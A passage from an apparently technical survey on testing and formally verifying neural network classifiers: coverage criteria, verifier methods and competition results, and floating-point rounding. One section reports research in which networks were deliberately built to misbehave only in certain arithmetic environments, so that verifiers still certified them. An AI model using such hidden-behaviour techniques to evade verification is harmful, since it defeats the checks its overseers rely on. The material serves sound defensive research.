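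Defenders of coverage have two main replies. The first is that the early criteria counted the wrong things. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) identifies a network's important components, uses them to judge a test set's diversity, and reports that this is effective on several systems and datasets. The second is that these studies judged coverage by the wrong standard, since a test set can cover a network broadly without containing many inputs that break it. Both replies recur in the debate over a newer type of criterion.

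### Criteria based on the distribution of outputs

Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses no threshold. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs across the test set. For a layer, it is the average size of the covariances between neurons, which measure how their outputs vary together. The network's total is the sum over its layers. Yuan and colleagues reported that NLC outperformed older criteria at both ranking test sets and guiding the generation of new tests.

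Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, argue that NLC isn't a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the first two tests.

Yuan and colleagues avoided this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In the example, starting with 5 and −5 gives a final score of 62.5, while starting with 10 and −10 gives 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the ImageNet test images 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.42% below the highest. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total for every network they tried. Because NLC has no upper limit,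 testers cannot use it to tell when testing is complete. Kim and colleagues accept that it could still help guide automatic test generation.

Kim and colleagues reject two assumptions that Yuan and colleagues had made about good coverage criteria. The first is that a good criterion should give a set of adversarial inputs a higher score than the ordinary test set. The second is that it should give a low score to images with adversarial changes that fail to flip the label. In ordinary software, a single test that reveals a fault usually covers less of the program than a broad set of tests that reveals none, and Kim and colleagues see no reason why neural networks should differ.

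To check the assumption about changes that don't flip the label, they used 101 faulty copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier, with faults that imitate common developer mistakes. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them. The same images with adversarial changes that did not flip the original network's label exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better tests, but they clearly had some value. Kim and colleagues suggest that such images lie closer to the decision boundary, where errors may appear when developers retrain a network.

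They also warn against relying on adversarial inputs alone, because a network could still make errors on difficult natural images that no attack can generate. Coverage research offers little help here because, according to Kim and colleagues, researchers have rarely evaluated coverage criteria on non-adversarial faults. It is more reasonable to add adversarial inputs to a broad test set than to replace the test set with them.

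### Tests that are not valid inputs

A generated image is a useful test only if it still has a definite right answer and resembles something the classifier might receive. Coverage scores rise with unusual activity in the network, and a meaningless image can produce plenty of it.

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) describes earlier work by Dola and colleagues, who used a model of the real data to check generated tests automatically. They found that generators that directly alter the raw input produce many invalid tests, and that these contribute to higher coverage scores, so coverage can rise because the tests have become worse. The paper also describes a study in which Riccio and Tonella asked people to judge generated inputs that had caused errors. The inputs were more likely to be invalid when the system under test was good, perhaps because the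 generator had to distort them further before the system failed.

Tools that aim for realistic images can also fail to produce them. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that DeepXplore and DeepTest, a similar tool for driving systems, turned many road scenes completely white but kept the original steering angle as the right answer. Nobody could steer correctly from a white picture, so an error on one is not a fault in the network.

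Comparing several networks doesn't solve this problem, because they may disagree about an image that has no right answer. Sekhon and Fleming found that the method also misses errors that all the networks share and marks some correct outputs as errors. Engineers who report how many faults such a tool finds should therefore have people check at least a random sample of them.

Adversarial inputs largely avoid the problem because a small perturbation budget preserves the right answer, but it also keeps the inputs close to the seed.

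### Coverage of the input space

Some arithmetic shows how close. The MNIST training set has 60,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 pixels each. If every pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, the possible images form a cube with 784 dimensions and a volume of 1. The images within 0.1 of a given one, by the largest change to any pixel, form a smaller box with sides of length 0.2. Together, the boxes around all 60,000 images have a volume of

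60,000 × 0.2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁴³

The boxes fill at most this share of the cube, and less if they overlap or extend beyond its edges. An adversarial search with a budget of 0.1 never leaves these boxes, however long it runs. It therefore finds only inputs close to known images, and it checks only a limited number of points even there.

Near the seed images, adversarial inputs find faults that test images and random changes miss. But a search that starts from a neatly written 7 covers only images within the perturbation budget, so the tester needs another seed to reach an unusual 7 that differs by more than that.

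Filling the whole cube would take 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, boxes of this size, which is unrealistic. Sun and colleagues discuss a proposal to divide the input space into boxes and test one point in each, and they call it computationally intractable.

Filling the cube wouldn't be a sensible goal either. Volume gives equal weight to every arrangement of pixel values, and nearly all of them are noise that no one would write or photograph. A test set could leave out almost the entire cube and still represent handwritten digits very well. Filling more of the cube also doesn't necessarily make the tests better. A single box of ±0.5 around a uniformly grey image would fill all of it, although a grey image tests nothing of interest. Widening the boxes around the digits to ±0.4, enough to make many of them unreadable, would still fill less than 10⁻⁷¹ of the cube. So 10⁻⁵⁴³ shows how local an adversarial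 search is, but it doesn't measure how much testing remains.

A more useful measure would consider the variety of realistic inputs. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (Mani, Tamilselvam and colleagues, 2019) examines where test images fall in a network's feature space, the values the network computes in its last layer. It checks whether the test set represents all classes equally, how many images lie near the centre of their class, and how many lie near the boundary between each pair of classes. Standard test sets often scored badly on these measures. When Mani and colleagues sampled new tests to correct this, the accuracy of two widely used types of network, VGG-19 and ResNet-20, dropped by more than 70%.

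The new test sets were chosen to favour difficult cases near the boundaries, so the drop doesn't mean the networks would perform as badly in use. Estimating their performance in use would require weighting each case by how often it is likely to occur.

Measuring variety in the network's own feature space has another problem. If an adversarial change makes a network mistake a 3 for a 9, the altered image may land among the 9s in that space and appear to fill a gap in coverage, though a person sees only another 3. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that measures that depend on the network give more assurance when testers combine them with measures that don't. In their review, Kim and colleagues describe one measure that doesn't depend on the network, Input Domain Coverage, which uses a separate model to reduce each image to a short list of features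 and then counts how many combinations of features the tests include. They report that it correlates strongly with fault detection.

### Coverage of the conditions of use

Engineers can count conditions of use more directly, by listing the factors that matter and checking which combinations the tests include. For example, a road-sign classifier might have to work with four kinds of weather, four kinds of light, four types of road, four cameras and four levels of sign wear, which makes 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. Testing them all may be too expensive, but there are only 160 pairs of conditions, such as fog with a worn sign, and 16 well-chosen scenes can include every pair.

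An adversarial input made from a sunny scene adds no combination to the count, because it leaves all five factors as they were.

Fog also changes an image by far more than the usual perturbation budget. As a simple model, suppose fog replaces 30% of each pixel's brightness with a light grey of 0.8. A black pixel then rises from 0 to 0.24, nearly eight times the common limit of 8/255. A new object, such as a fallen tree, replaces whole areas of the image. A budget large enough to allow such changes would also allow changes that alter the right answer, such as painting a different number on a speed-limit sign.

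Starting the search from foggy photographs is more promising, because it then tests inputs close to foggy scenes. But someone has to collect and label those photographs first, and the photographs themselves fill the gap in test coverage before the search begins. The adversarial inputs only show whether small changes can also flip the label in fog.

Another approach is to search over the conditions themselves. DeepXplore did this in a limited way by changing the brightness of a whole scene or adding small black rectangles to imitate dirt on a lens. According to Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, a tool called DeepRoad goes further by using a generative network to produce realistic driving scenes in different weather. They add that the images from DeepTest, which applies simpler changes such as blurring and scaling, were not realistic enough for testing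 real-world systems. These tools search deliberately, but their changes are usually too large for the outputs to count as adversarial inputs in the strict sense.

They can also explore only the conditions their developers thought to include. Pei and colleagues describe a crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a white trailer with an unusually high ride height against a bright sky. The company's tests had not included such a case, and small changes to the pixels of other road scenes would not have produced one.

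## Proving that no flipping change exists, in the model and in the deployed program

A search tests individual points, so it leaves almost all of the space around an image unchecked. A formal verification program, or verifier, can cover every point in the region around one image at once. Verifiers now do this within minutes for many small and medium-sized networks. But their proofs usually apply to the network as a mathematical function, and the deployed program can produce slightly different scores.

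### Bounding the right label's lead

For each wrong label, a verifier calculates how low the correct label's lead in score could fall across all inputs in the region. If every lead stays above zero, no input in the region flips the label.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how this works. It uses ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

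h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.1

Here y is the correct label's score minus the only other label's score. At the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 0.2, h₂ is 0 and y is 0.3. With ε = 0.1, x₁ can range from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0.3 to 0.5.

The quickest method, interval bound propagation, keeps track of only the lowest and highest value that each quantity could have:

1. x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.4.
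2. x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. y is therefore at least 0 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1.

A lower bound of −0.1 proves neither that the label always holds nor that it ever flips, so the verdict is "unknown". The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂. No single input produces both, since h₁ reaches 0 only at (0.5, 0.5) and h₂ reaches 0.2 only at (0.7, 0.5).

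Linear bounds are tighter because they preserve the way each quantity depends on the inputs. Since x₁ − x₂ is never negative in this region, h₁ is exactly x₁ − x₂. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 can have either sign, so the graph of h₂ has a bend in it. The verifier replaces the bend with a straight line that lies on or above it:

h₂ ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1

Substituting this into the formula for y gives

y ≥ (x₁ − x₂) − ½(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.5

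The right-hand side is lowest at (0.5, 0.5), where it equals 0, which is better than −0.1 but still doesn't rule out a tie. In larger networks a verifier also needs lines below the bends, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang explain that such a line is valid with any slope from 0 to 1. So the verifier can adjust the slopes to get the tightest result.

### Splitting the problem into cases

Branch-and-bound methods split the problem whenever the bounds are inconclusive, then bound each part separately. In the example, the only uncertainty is the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1:

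- If it is zero or negative, h₂ is 0. Then y = h₁ + 0.1, which is at least 0.1.
- If it is positive, h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. Then y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1 = 1.1 − 2x₂. Since x₂ is at most 0.5, y is again at least 0.1.

Every input in the region belongs to one of these cases, so y is at least 0.1 throughout and the label cannot flip.

A verifier can split the inputs instead of the neurons. Halving both input ranges in the example gives four smaller squares. Interval bounds then prove two of them robust but give a bound of exactly 0 for the other two, which need further splitting. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. A small colour photograph has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers for image networks usually split neurons.

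Other verifiers describe the whole network to a general-purpose solver and ask it for an input that breaks the property. In mixed-integer linear programming, each neuron of uncertain sign gets a switch, δ, that is either 0 or 1. If s stands for x₁ + x₂ − 1, the rules for h₂ are

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ s, h₂ ≤ 0.2δ, h₂ ≤ s + 0.2(1 − δ)

Setting δ to 0 forces h₂ to be 0, and setting it to 1 forces h₂ to equal s, so these rules describe the neuron exactly. The solver then looks for values that satisfy all the rules and make y zero or less. It finds none, which proves the property. Reluplex, the verifier that Carlini and colleagues used to find minimum distances, belongs to a related family called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers. It temporarily allows some neurons to violate the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only when the repairs keep failing.

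All these exact methods can become very slow. A network with k neurons of uncertain sign may require checking up to 2ᵏ cases, and a larger ε or more layers makes more signs uncertain. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues) tests α,β-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound verifier, on three digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer. At ε = 0.05, the verifier ran out of time on 1.6% of images for the two-layer network, 19.7% for the four-layer one and 27.5% for the six-layer one.

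### What the verdicts mean

A verifier can return "true" (the property holds), "false" (it does not) or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "true", and as complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, as the example shows. A search that returned "true" whenever it found no adversarial input would be complete but unsound.

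Completeness assumes unlimited time. In practice, even a complete verifier has a time limit, and a timeout is equivalent to "unknown". Many tools also report their verdicts in a confusing way. They search for a counterexample, so "unsat" means that the property holds and "sat" means that it fails.

Szász and colleagues note that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result from the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex. Running the network on a proposed counterexample quickly shows whether it is valid, but every known method for deciding whether one exists can take exponential time on the hardest networks. Many networks are much easier to verify than this worst case.

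### What current verifiers can handle

The best evidence on current performance comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools run on hardware of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 cases, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on seven of the 24 sets of cases.

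| Task | Parameters | Input values | Time limit per case | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Filtering of sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
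| Photographs, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, networks with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifying these properties of the aircraft networks originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. α,β-CROWN now proves many of them in about two seconds. Much of its success comes from splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that tries PGD and then linear bounds without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

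A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every case for VGG16, by far the largest network, but some of those cases allow only a single pixel to change. It left 77 cases unsolved for vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, although that set's creators had already simplified the networks to make them easier to verify. An object-detection set also replaces most of the original network with a much smaller one, and a proof about a simplified network does not apply to the full one.

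The 94% is also not the share of images that verifiers can prove robust, because the sentence filters supply almost a third of the cases and the α,β-CROWN team, which supplied three of the sets of photographs, removed images that were too easy to prove. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust, is a better measure for images. It is a lower limit on robust accuracy, while a search gives an upper limit.

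Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, measured certified accuracy for six networks trained to make proofs easier. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the better network had a certified accuracy of 35.49% and classified only 57.19% of unaltered images correctly. The leading RobustBench model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack at the same ε and 93.6% on unaltered images. At present, a developer who wants proofs for many images has to accept a much less accurate classifier.

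Time limits can also distort comparisons between networks. At ε = 2/255, one CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with the verifier timing out on 6.58% of the images. A wider network had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with timeouts on 14.33%. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrower network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one, so the wider network could be more robust.

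### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is a program and may have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted one wrong or unsupported result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 for Agate. Agate's developer attributes its poor performance partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 cases solved, had no wrong or unsupported results. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

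"False" verdicts are easier to check than "true" ones. The organisers can run the network on a counterexample to see whether the property fails, but tools do not have to supply similar evidence for their proofs. A wrong proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample or someone already knows the right answer. For the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the next best tool reported 123. The set's creators had already removed images for which a search found a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also had ten wrong or unsupported results on other sets, so its 200 proofs need independent confirmation. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

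Some valid counterexamples do not reveal a real error. Afzal and colleagues manually checked 695 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found for a digit classifier at ε = 0.03. They judged the network's new label reasonable for 79 of them (11%), such as a 0 that also looked like a 6. For a classifier of small photographs, they judged it reasonable for 35 of 615 (6%). These images violate local robustness as usually defined, but they are not adversarial inputs, because the new label is also correct. When the researchers allowed the network to give any label that was plausible for the original image according to several other classifiers, only 22 of the 682 counterexamples for the digit classifier had a reasonable new label.

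### What a proof leaves open

The proof for the small network covers every point in its square, including points that no test would reach, but no points outside it. At (0.6, 0.56), just outside the square, h₁ is 0.04, h₂ is 0.16 and y is −0.02, so the label has flipped. Likewise, a proof for a photograph covers only changes up to its ε, and other photographs need their own proofs.

A proof also covers only the kind of change that its distance measures. Suppose a verifier proves that no change of up to 8/255 in each pixel value flips the label of a small colour photograph with 3,072 pixel values. The proof does not cover changing a single value by 0.5, although that change has a Euclidean length of only 0.5, the usual limit on the Euclidean leaderboard. Conversely, if a proof covers all changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5, it guarantees the label when every value may change at once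 only for changes of up to 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009, in each value. Rotating or shifting the picture can change many pixels by large amounts, which neither proof covers.

Verifiers can handle some of these other changes if someone describes them mathematically. One set of 100 cases in the competition covers cameras that move or turn indoors. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of them and disproved six. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, and proofs for movements that a robot would make remain much harder.

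Proofs can be much broader when a network has few inputs. Another set in the competition contains networks with two to six inputs that help certify the safety of control systems. The required properties must hold for every state within the system's bounds, not just near selected examples. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cases, proving six and disproving six. For such networks, a proof can cover every possible input, as long as the bounds include every state that can occur.

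### Whether certificates make a system secure

Researchers often call a proven radius around an input a certificate. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They mainly object that a certificate, like local robustness, can hold for a wrong label. Even an adversarial input can have a certificate if it lies far enough inside the region of the wrong class.

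An evaluator with a labelled test set can require the right label as well as a certificate, but in deployment nobody knows the right label of an incoming image. A certificate can still show that an attacker did not flip the label. If the image has a certificate of radius ε, and an attacker could have changed it by at most ε, measured by the same distance, the model must give the original image the same label. That label may still be wrong for other reasons, and the conclusion fails if the attacker made a larger or different kind of change.

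Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search, so they recommend restricting access to the certificates. They are most concerned about how people interpret the word "guarantee". A company that believes its classifier is certified against attack may neglect other safeguards, which they describe as a risk of "security theater".

They acknowledge the reply that a partial improvement still improves security, and there is a good case for it. Defences against particular attacks have repeatedly failed against new ones, while a sound proof rules out every attack within its region, including those nobody has thought of. It also removes the doubt that remains when a search finds no attack. Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend proofs for safety-critical and security-critical decisions, where the benefit can justify the heavy computation.

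The clearest example comes from aviation. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, gave the competition networks that estimate how long a mechanical part will last. The company explains that certification authorities expect high-assurance methods for safety-critical functions, and that engineers have to show there is no unintended behaviour. One of its properties requires the estimate to stay within an expected range when the sensor readings are within given limits. A proof covers all the readings within those limits, of which testing could check only a few. The leading tools settled all 62 of the company's cases.

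The objections of Cullen and colleagues are therefore strongest against a general claim that a classifier is secure, and they only slightly weaken a claim that states the inputs, the distance, ε and the required label. Some certificates are statistical and hold only with a stated confidence, which the claim should also include.

### Why the program can differ from the model

Even a correct proof about the model may not apply to the deployed program, because computers round the results of their calculations. Most neural networks use floating-point numbers, which store a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The common 64-bit format has 53 significant binary digits, so the next number it can represent after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2.

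Adding 1 to 2⁵³ therefore gives 2⁵³ again after rounding. As a result, the order of a sum can change its answer:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

Exact arithmetic gives 1 both times. The numbers inside a neural network are usually much smaller, and so are the rounding errors, but each neuron may add thousands of terms. A graphics processor (GPU) divides such a sum among many parallel units and may combine their results in whatever order they finish. The order can also depend on the software library, the hardware and the number of images the program processes together. The same network can therefore give the same image slightly different scores on two machines, or in two runs on the same machine.

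Rounding already complicates the competition. In earlier years, the organisers allowed a small tolerance when they checked counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property while another reported an input that counted as a counterexample only because of the tolerance. In 2026 they required the input to lie exactly within the region and recalculated the output with one fixed program. A tool still gets its points if the output breaks the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, but the result does not count as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that some borderline verdicts will still depend on which program calculates the output.

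Storing an image in 8 bits can erase an adversarial input, but it doesn't weaken a proof, because a proof for all pixel values within ε already covers every 8-bit image in that region. Storing the network's weights at lower precision, however, changes the function the network computes, so a proof about the original network may not hold for the deployed one.

### Networks built to mislead a verifier

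Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the output that exact arithmetic would give, even though the verifier itself uses floating-point numbers. A practically sound verifier bounds every output that the deployed program could produce. They prove that a theoretically sound verifier may not be practically sound. Interval bounds are practically sound if they follow the program's exact order of operations, but may not be if that order is unknown or varies.

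Checking every order of addition may not be feasible, because a sum of many terms can be added in an enormous number of orders. Szász and colleagues show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always produce the lowest total. They suspect that finding the order that does is NP-hard.

To test real tools, researchers altered a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the number format or the order of operations. The altered classifiers scored 98.11% in some environments and 0.11% in others. Anyone who knows enough about the environment where a network will run can build one that misbehaves only there.

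They then ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test images: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN (in three configurations), GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. A practically sound verifier should have certified none of these images.

| Altered network | Verifiers that detected the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|
| Depends on number format | None |
| Depends on order, easy to detect | All eight |
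| Depends on order, harder | DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono |
| Depends on order, hardest | None |

Szász and colleagues attribute those tools' successes on the harder network to luck, since the theory gives no guarantee for them either. The last network never misbehaved in any of the eight environments they tried. They argue that a verifier should still detect that it could, because nobody can easily list every order that a complicated system might use.

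These results matter most to someone who receives a network from a source they don't trust. A proof that ignores the deployed program gives no protection against a supplier who has hidden something in that program. The experiment does not show how often honestly trained networks behave differently from what was proved about them, because Szász and colleagues designed their networks to make that difference as large as possible.

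### Label changes from ordinary reordering

In an honestly trained network, reordering a sum can flip a label only if the top two scores are almost equal. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, measured how close the scores must be for a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs. They placed inputs exactly on its decision boundary, where the score should be 0, and ran the same calculation 1,000 times on a GPU. The score varied by up to about 0.0000000009 in either direction, and some misclassifications occurred only once in 1,000 runs.

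In simulations of other possible orders, the score varied about three times as much. But once an input was 0.0000000024 from the boundary, none of the simulated orders changed its label. These figures are for 64-bit numbers, and the distances are larger for the less precise formats that many deployed networks use.

*Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* also covers graph neural networks, which process data such as networks of linked documents. Shanmugavelu and colleagues conclude that standard robustness results can overstate robustness by up to 4.6% because they ignore the order of operations. This figure is a maximum, and their worst-case method searches for the most damaging order, so it does not measure how often labels change in normal use. They also found that a second program on the same GPU could influence the order. By choosing that program's workload,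 they pushed inputs near the linear classifier's boundary towards a chosen label at least 82.7% of the time.

*On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) compared the highest-scoring class before and after reordering in repeated random trials. The scores changed, but the measured flip rate was zero for both 16-bit formats tested.

The two results are compatible because Shanmugavelu and colleagues chose inputs on the decision boundary. Neither result gives the flip rate for a deployed classifier, which would depend on how many of its inputs have almost tied scores. An engineer can estimate that rate by recording the gap between the top two scores for typical inputs and comparing it with how much the scores vary between repeated runs.

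### Making a proof apply to the program

One precaution against rounding error is to prove that the lead exceeds some positive margin, not just zero. The small network's lead is at least 0.1, so its label would stay the same under any total rounding error below 0.1. The linear bound of exactly 0 would have left no room for rounding error.

The rounding error in a sum of n terms, added in any order, is at most about n × u × S, where S is the sum of the terms' absolute values and u is the relative rounding error of one operation. In the 32-bit format, u is about 0.00000006, so a sum of 1,000 terms with S = 100 could be wrong by up to about 0.006. A verifier would have to add an allowance for this error at every layer and carry it through to the output. If a network's internal values are very large, the allowance will also be large, and the verifier will return "unknown" instead of wrongly returning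 "true".

A second option is to keep the environment fixed. If the program always uses the same number format, rounding rule and order of operations, the verifier can follow the same steps and bound the actual output. Szász and colleagues regard deterministic environments as a great advantage, but the verifier then has to account for every detail of the environment. If a new library version or a different GPU changes the order of operations, the old proof no longer applies.

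Fixed-point arithmetic avoids much of the difficulty. It stores every number as a whole multiple of a small step, such as 1/256, so adding numbers means adding whole numbers. The total is the same in any order, provided that no total along the way is too large for the format. Multiplication still requires rounding, but each rounding error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practically sound verification.

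Verifying the fixed-point program itself has been slow. In *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks*, Sena, Alves and colleagues (2020) analysed networks written in CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming language, and modelled the individual bits of each number. They found violations in 85.8% of 21 test cases for a small image-recognition network and confirmed the adversarial inputs by running them separately. The median run took about 46 hours. Tools have improved since, but the main competition still measures speed and scale on models, so its results don't show how long the same proofs would take for deployed programs.

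## Relating adversarial distance to error rates under random noise

If an adversarial input lies close to an image, some small change to the image flips the classifier's output, but random noise may never make that change. The probability that noise causes an error depends mainly on how strong the noise is relative to the distance to the nearest error. If the decision boundary is flat, a short formula gives this probability exactly, and measurements suggest the formula is roughly right for many neural networks.

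### The half-space relation

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied Gaussian noise, which adds an independent, normally distributed random number to each pixel value. They assumed that the noise never changes the right answer. If the classifier is linear, its errors then fill a half-space, which is everything on the far side of a flat boundary, and

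d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- d is the Euclidean distance from the original image to the nearest error.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise at each pixel.
- μ is the error rate, the probability that a noisy copy of the image gets the wrong label.
- Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, because 1% of draws fall below −2.33.

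The derivation splits the noise into movement straight towards or away from the boundary and movement parallel to it, which cannot change the label. The Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation σ in every direction, so the movement towards the boundary is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The label flips when this movement exceeds d, which happens with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ). Solving for d gives the formula.

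Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier with a 1% error rate under random noise with σ = 0.1. The nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the original image. A typical noisy copy is much further away, because the changes to its 3,072 pixel values have a combined length of about 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54. An attacker can therefore flip the label with a change 24 times shorter than random changes that are harmless 99% of the time. With only three input values, typical noise would have a length of 0.17, shorter than the distance to the nearest error.

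By the same formula, a linear classifier would need an error rate below about 3 in 10 million under random noise with σ = 0.1 to have no errors within a Euclidean distance of 0.5, the usual limit on adversarial changes for CIFAR-10.

### The same boundary under weaker noise

Now keep the boundary at a distance of 0.23 and change only the noise.

| σ | Typical length of the noise | Chance that a noisy copy gets the wrong label |
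|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.09 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 5.54 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 2.77 | About 2 in a million |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | About 10⁻¹¹⁹ |

Suppose a fixed camera photographs the same scene 30 times a second, with new random noise in each image. At σ = 0.1, the classifier would make an error about every three seconds. At σ = 0.05 it would make one every five or six hours, and at σ = 0.01 it would never make one. An attack would find the same adversarial input at the same distance in all three cases. Estimating how often random noise will cause errors therefore requires knowing the noise level as well as the distance.

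Even at σ = 0.01, the noise is more than twice as long as the adversarial change, but almost all of it is parallel to the boundary.

The direction of the noise matters as much as its size. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to Gaussian noise that is correlated between pixels. The chance of an error depends on the standard deviation of the noise in the direction of the nearest error. Suppose that direction involves every pixel equally, and the noise always moves the whole image forwards or backwards along it. If the standard deviation is 0.01 at each pixel, it is 0.55 in that direction, and the chance of an error is 34%, compared with 10⁻¹¹⁹ for independent noise of the same size at each pixel. Changes in weather or lighting also affect many pixels together, so tests with independent noise are a poor guide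 to their effects.

Franceschi and colleagues also studied noise that changes each pixel by a uniformly random amount up to a fixed limit. For a linear classifier with typical weights and n input pixels, that limit must be roughly √n times the smallest adversarial change before the noise causes errors at a given low rate. This factor is close to 1 if the classifier uses only one pixel.

### Extra errors across a test set

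The half-space relation applies to a single image. Across a test set, weak noise causes errors mainly in the few images very close to the boundary, so the average adversarial distance is a poor predictor of the number of errors.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) made an early estimate of this number in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*. They trained three linear classifiers on MNIST digits with different strengths of regularisation, a training penalty that limits overfitting. They then searched along the gradient for the smallest change to each image that flipped its classification, and used the distribution of these distances to predict how many extra errors would result from Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01, which people can hardly see.

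| Regularisation | Average distance to an error | Errors without noise | Extra errors predicted | Extra errors measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.27 | 6.02% | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| Medium | 0.47 | 6.29% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Strong | 1.27 | 8.93% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

For the first classifier, the average image was 27 standard deviations from an error, so noise would almost never change its classification. The few extra errors must have come from images much closer to the boundary. The predictions have the right order of magnitude, but 0.01% is only one image in 10,000, which is too few for a precise comparison.

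Lyu and colleagues concluded that worries about adversarial inputs were somewhat overcautious because such errors are rare compared with ordinary ones. This conclusion is reasonable for these classifiers under weak random noise, but it doesn't apply to attackers, who choose their changes deliberately. It also fails at higher noise levels. At σ = 0.3, the weakly regularised classifier mislabelled 40.07% of images, well above the predicted 25.47%. The prediction was based only on the nearest error, but strong noise can push a digit into any of several wrong classes.

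### What the isoperimetric inequality adds

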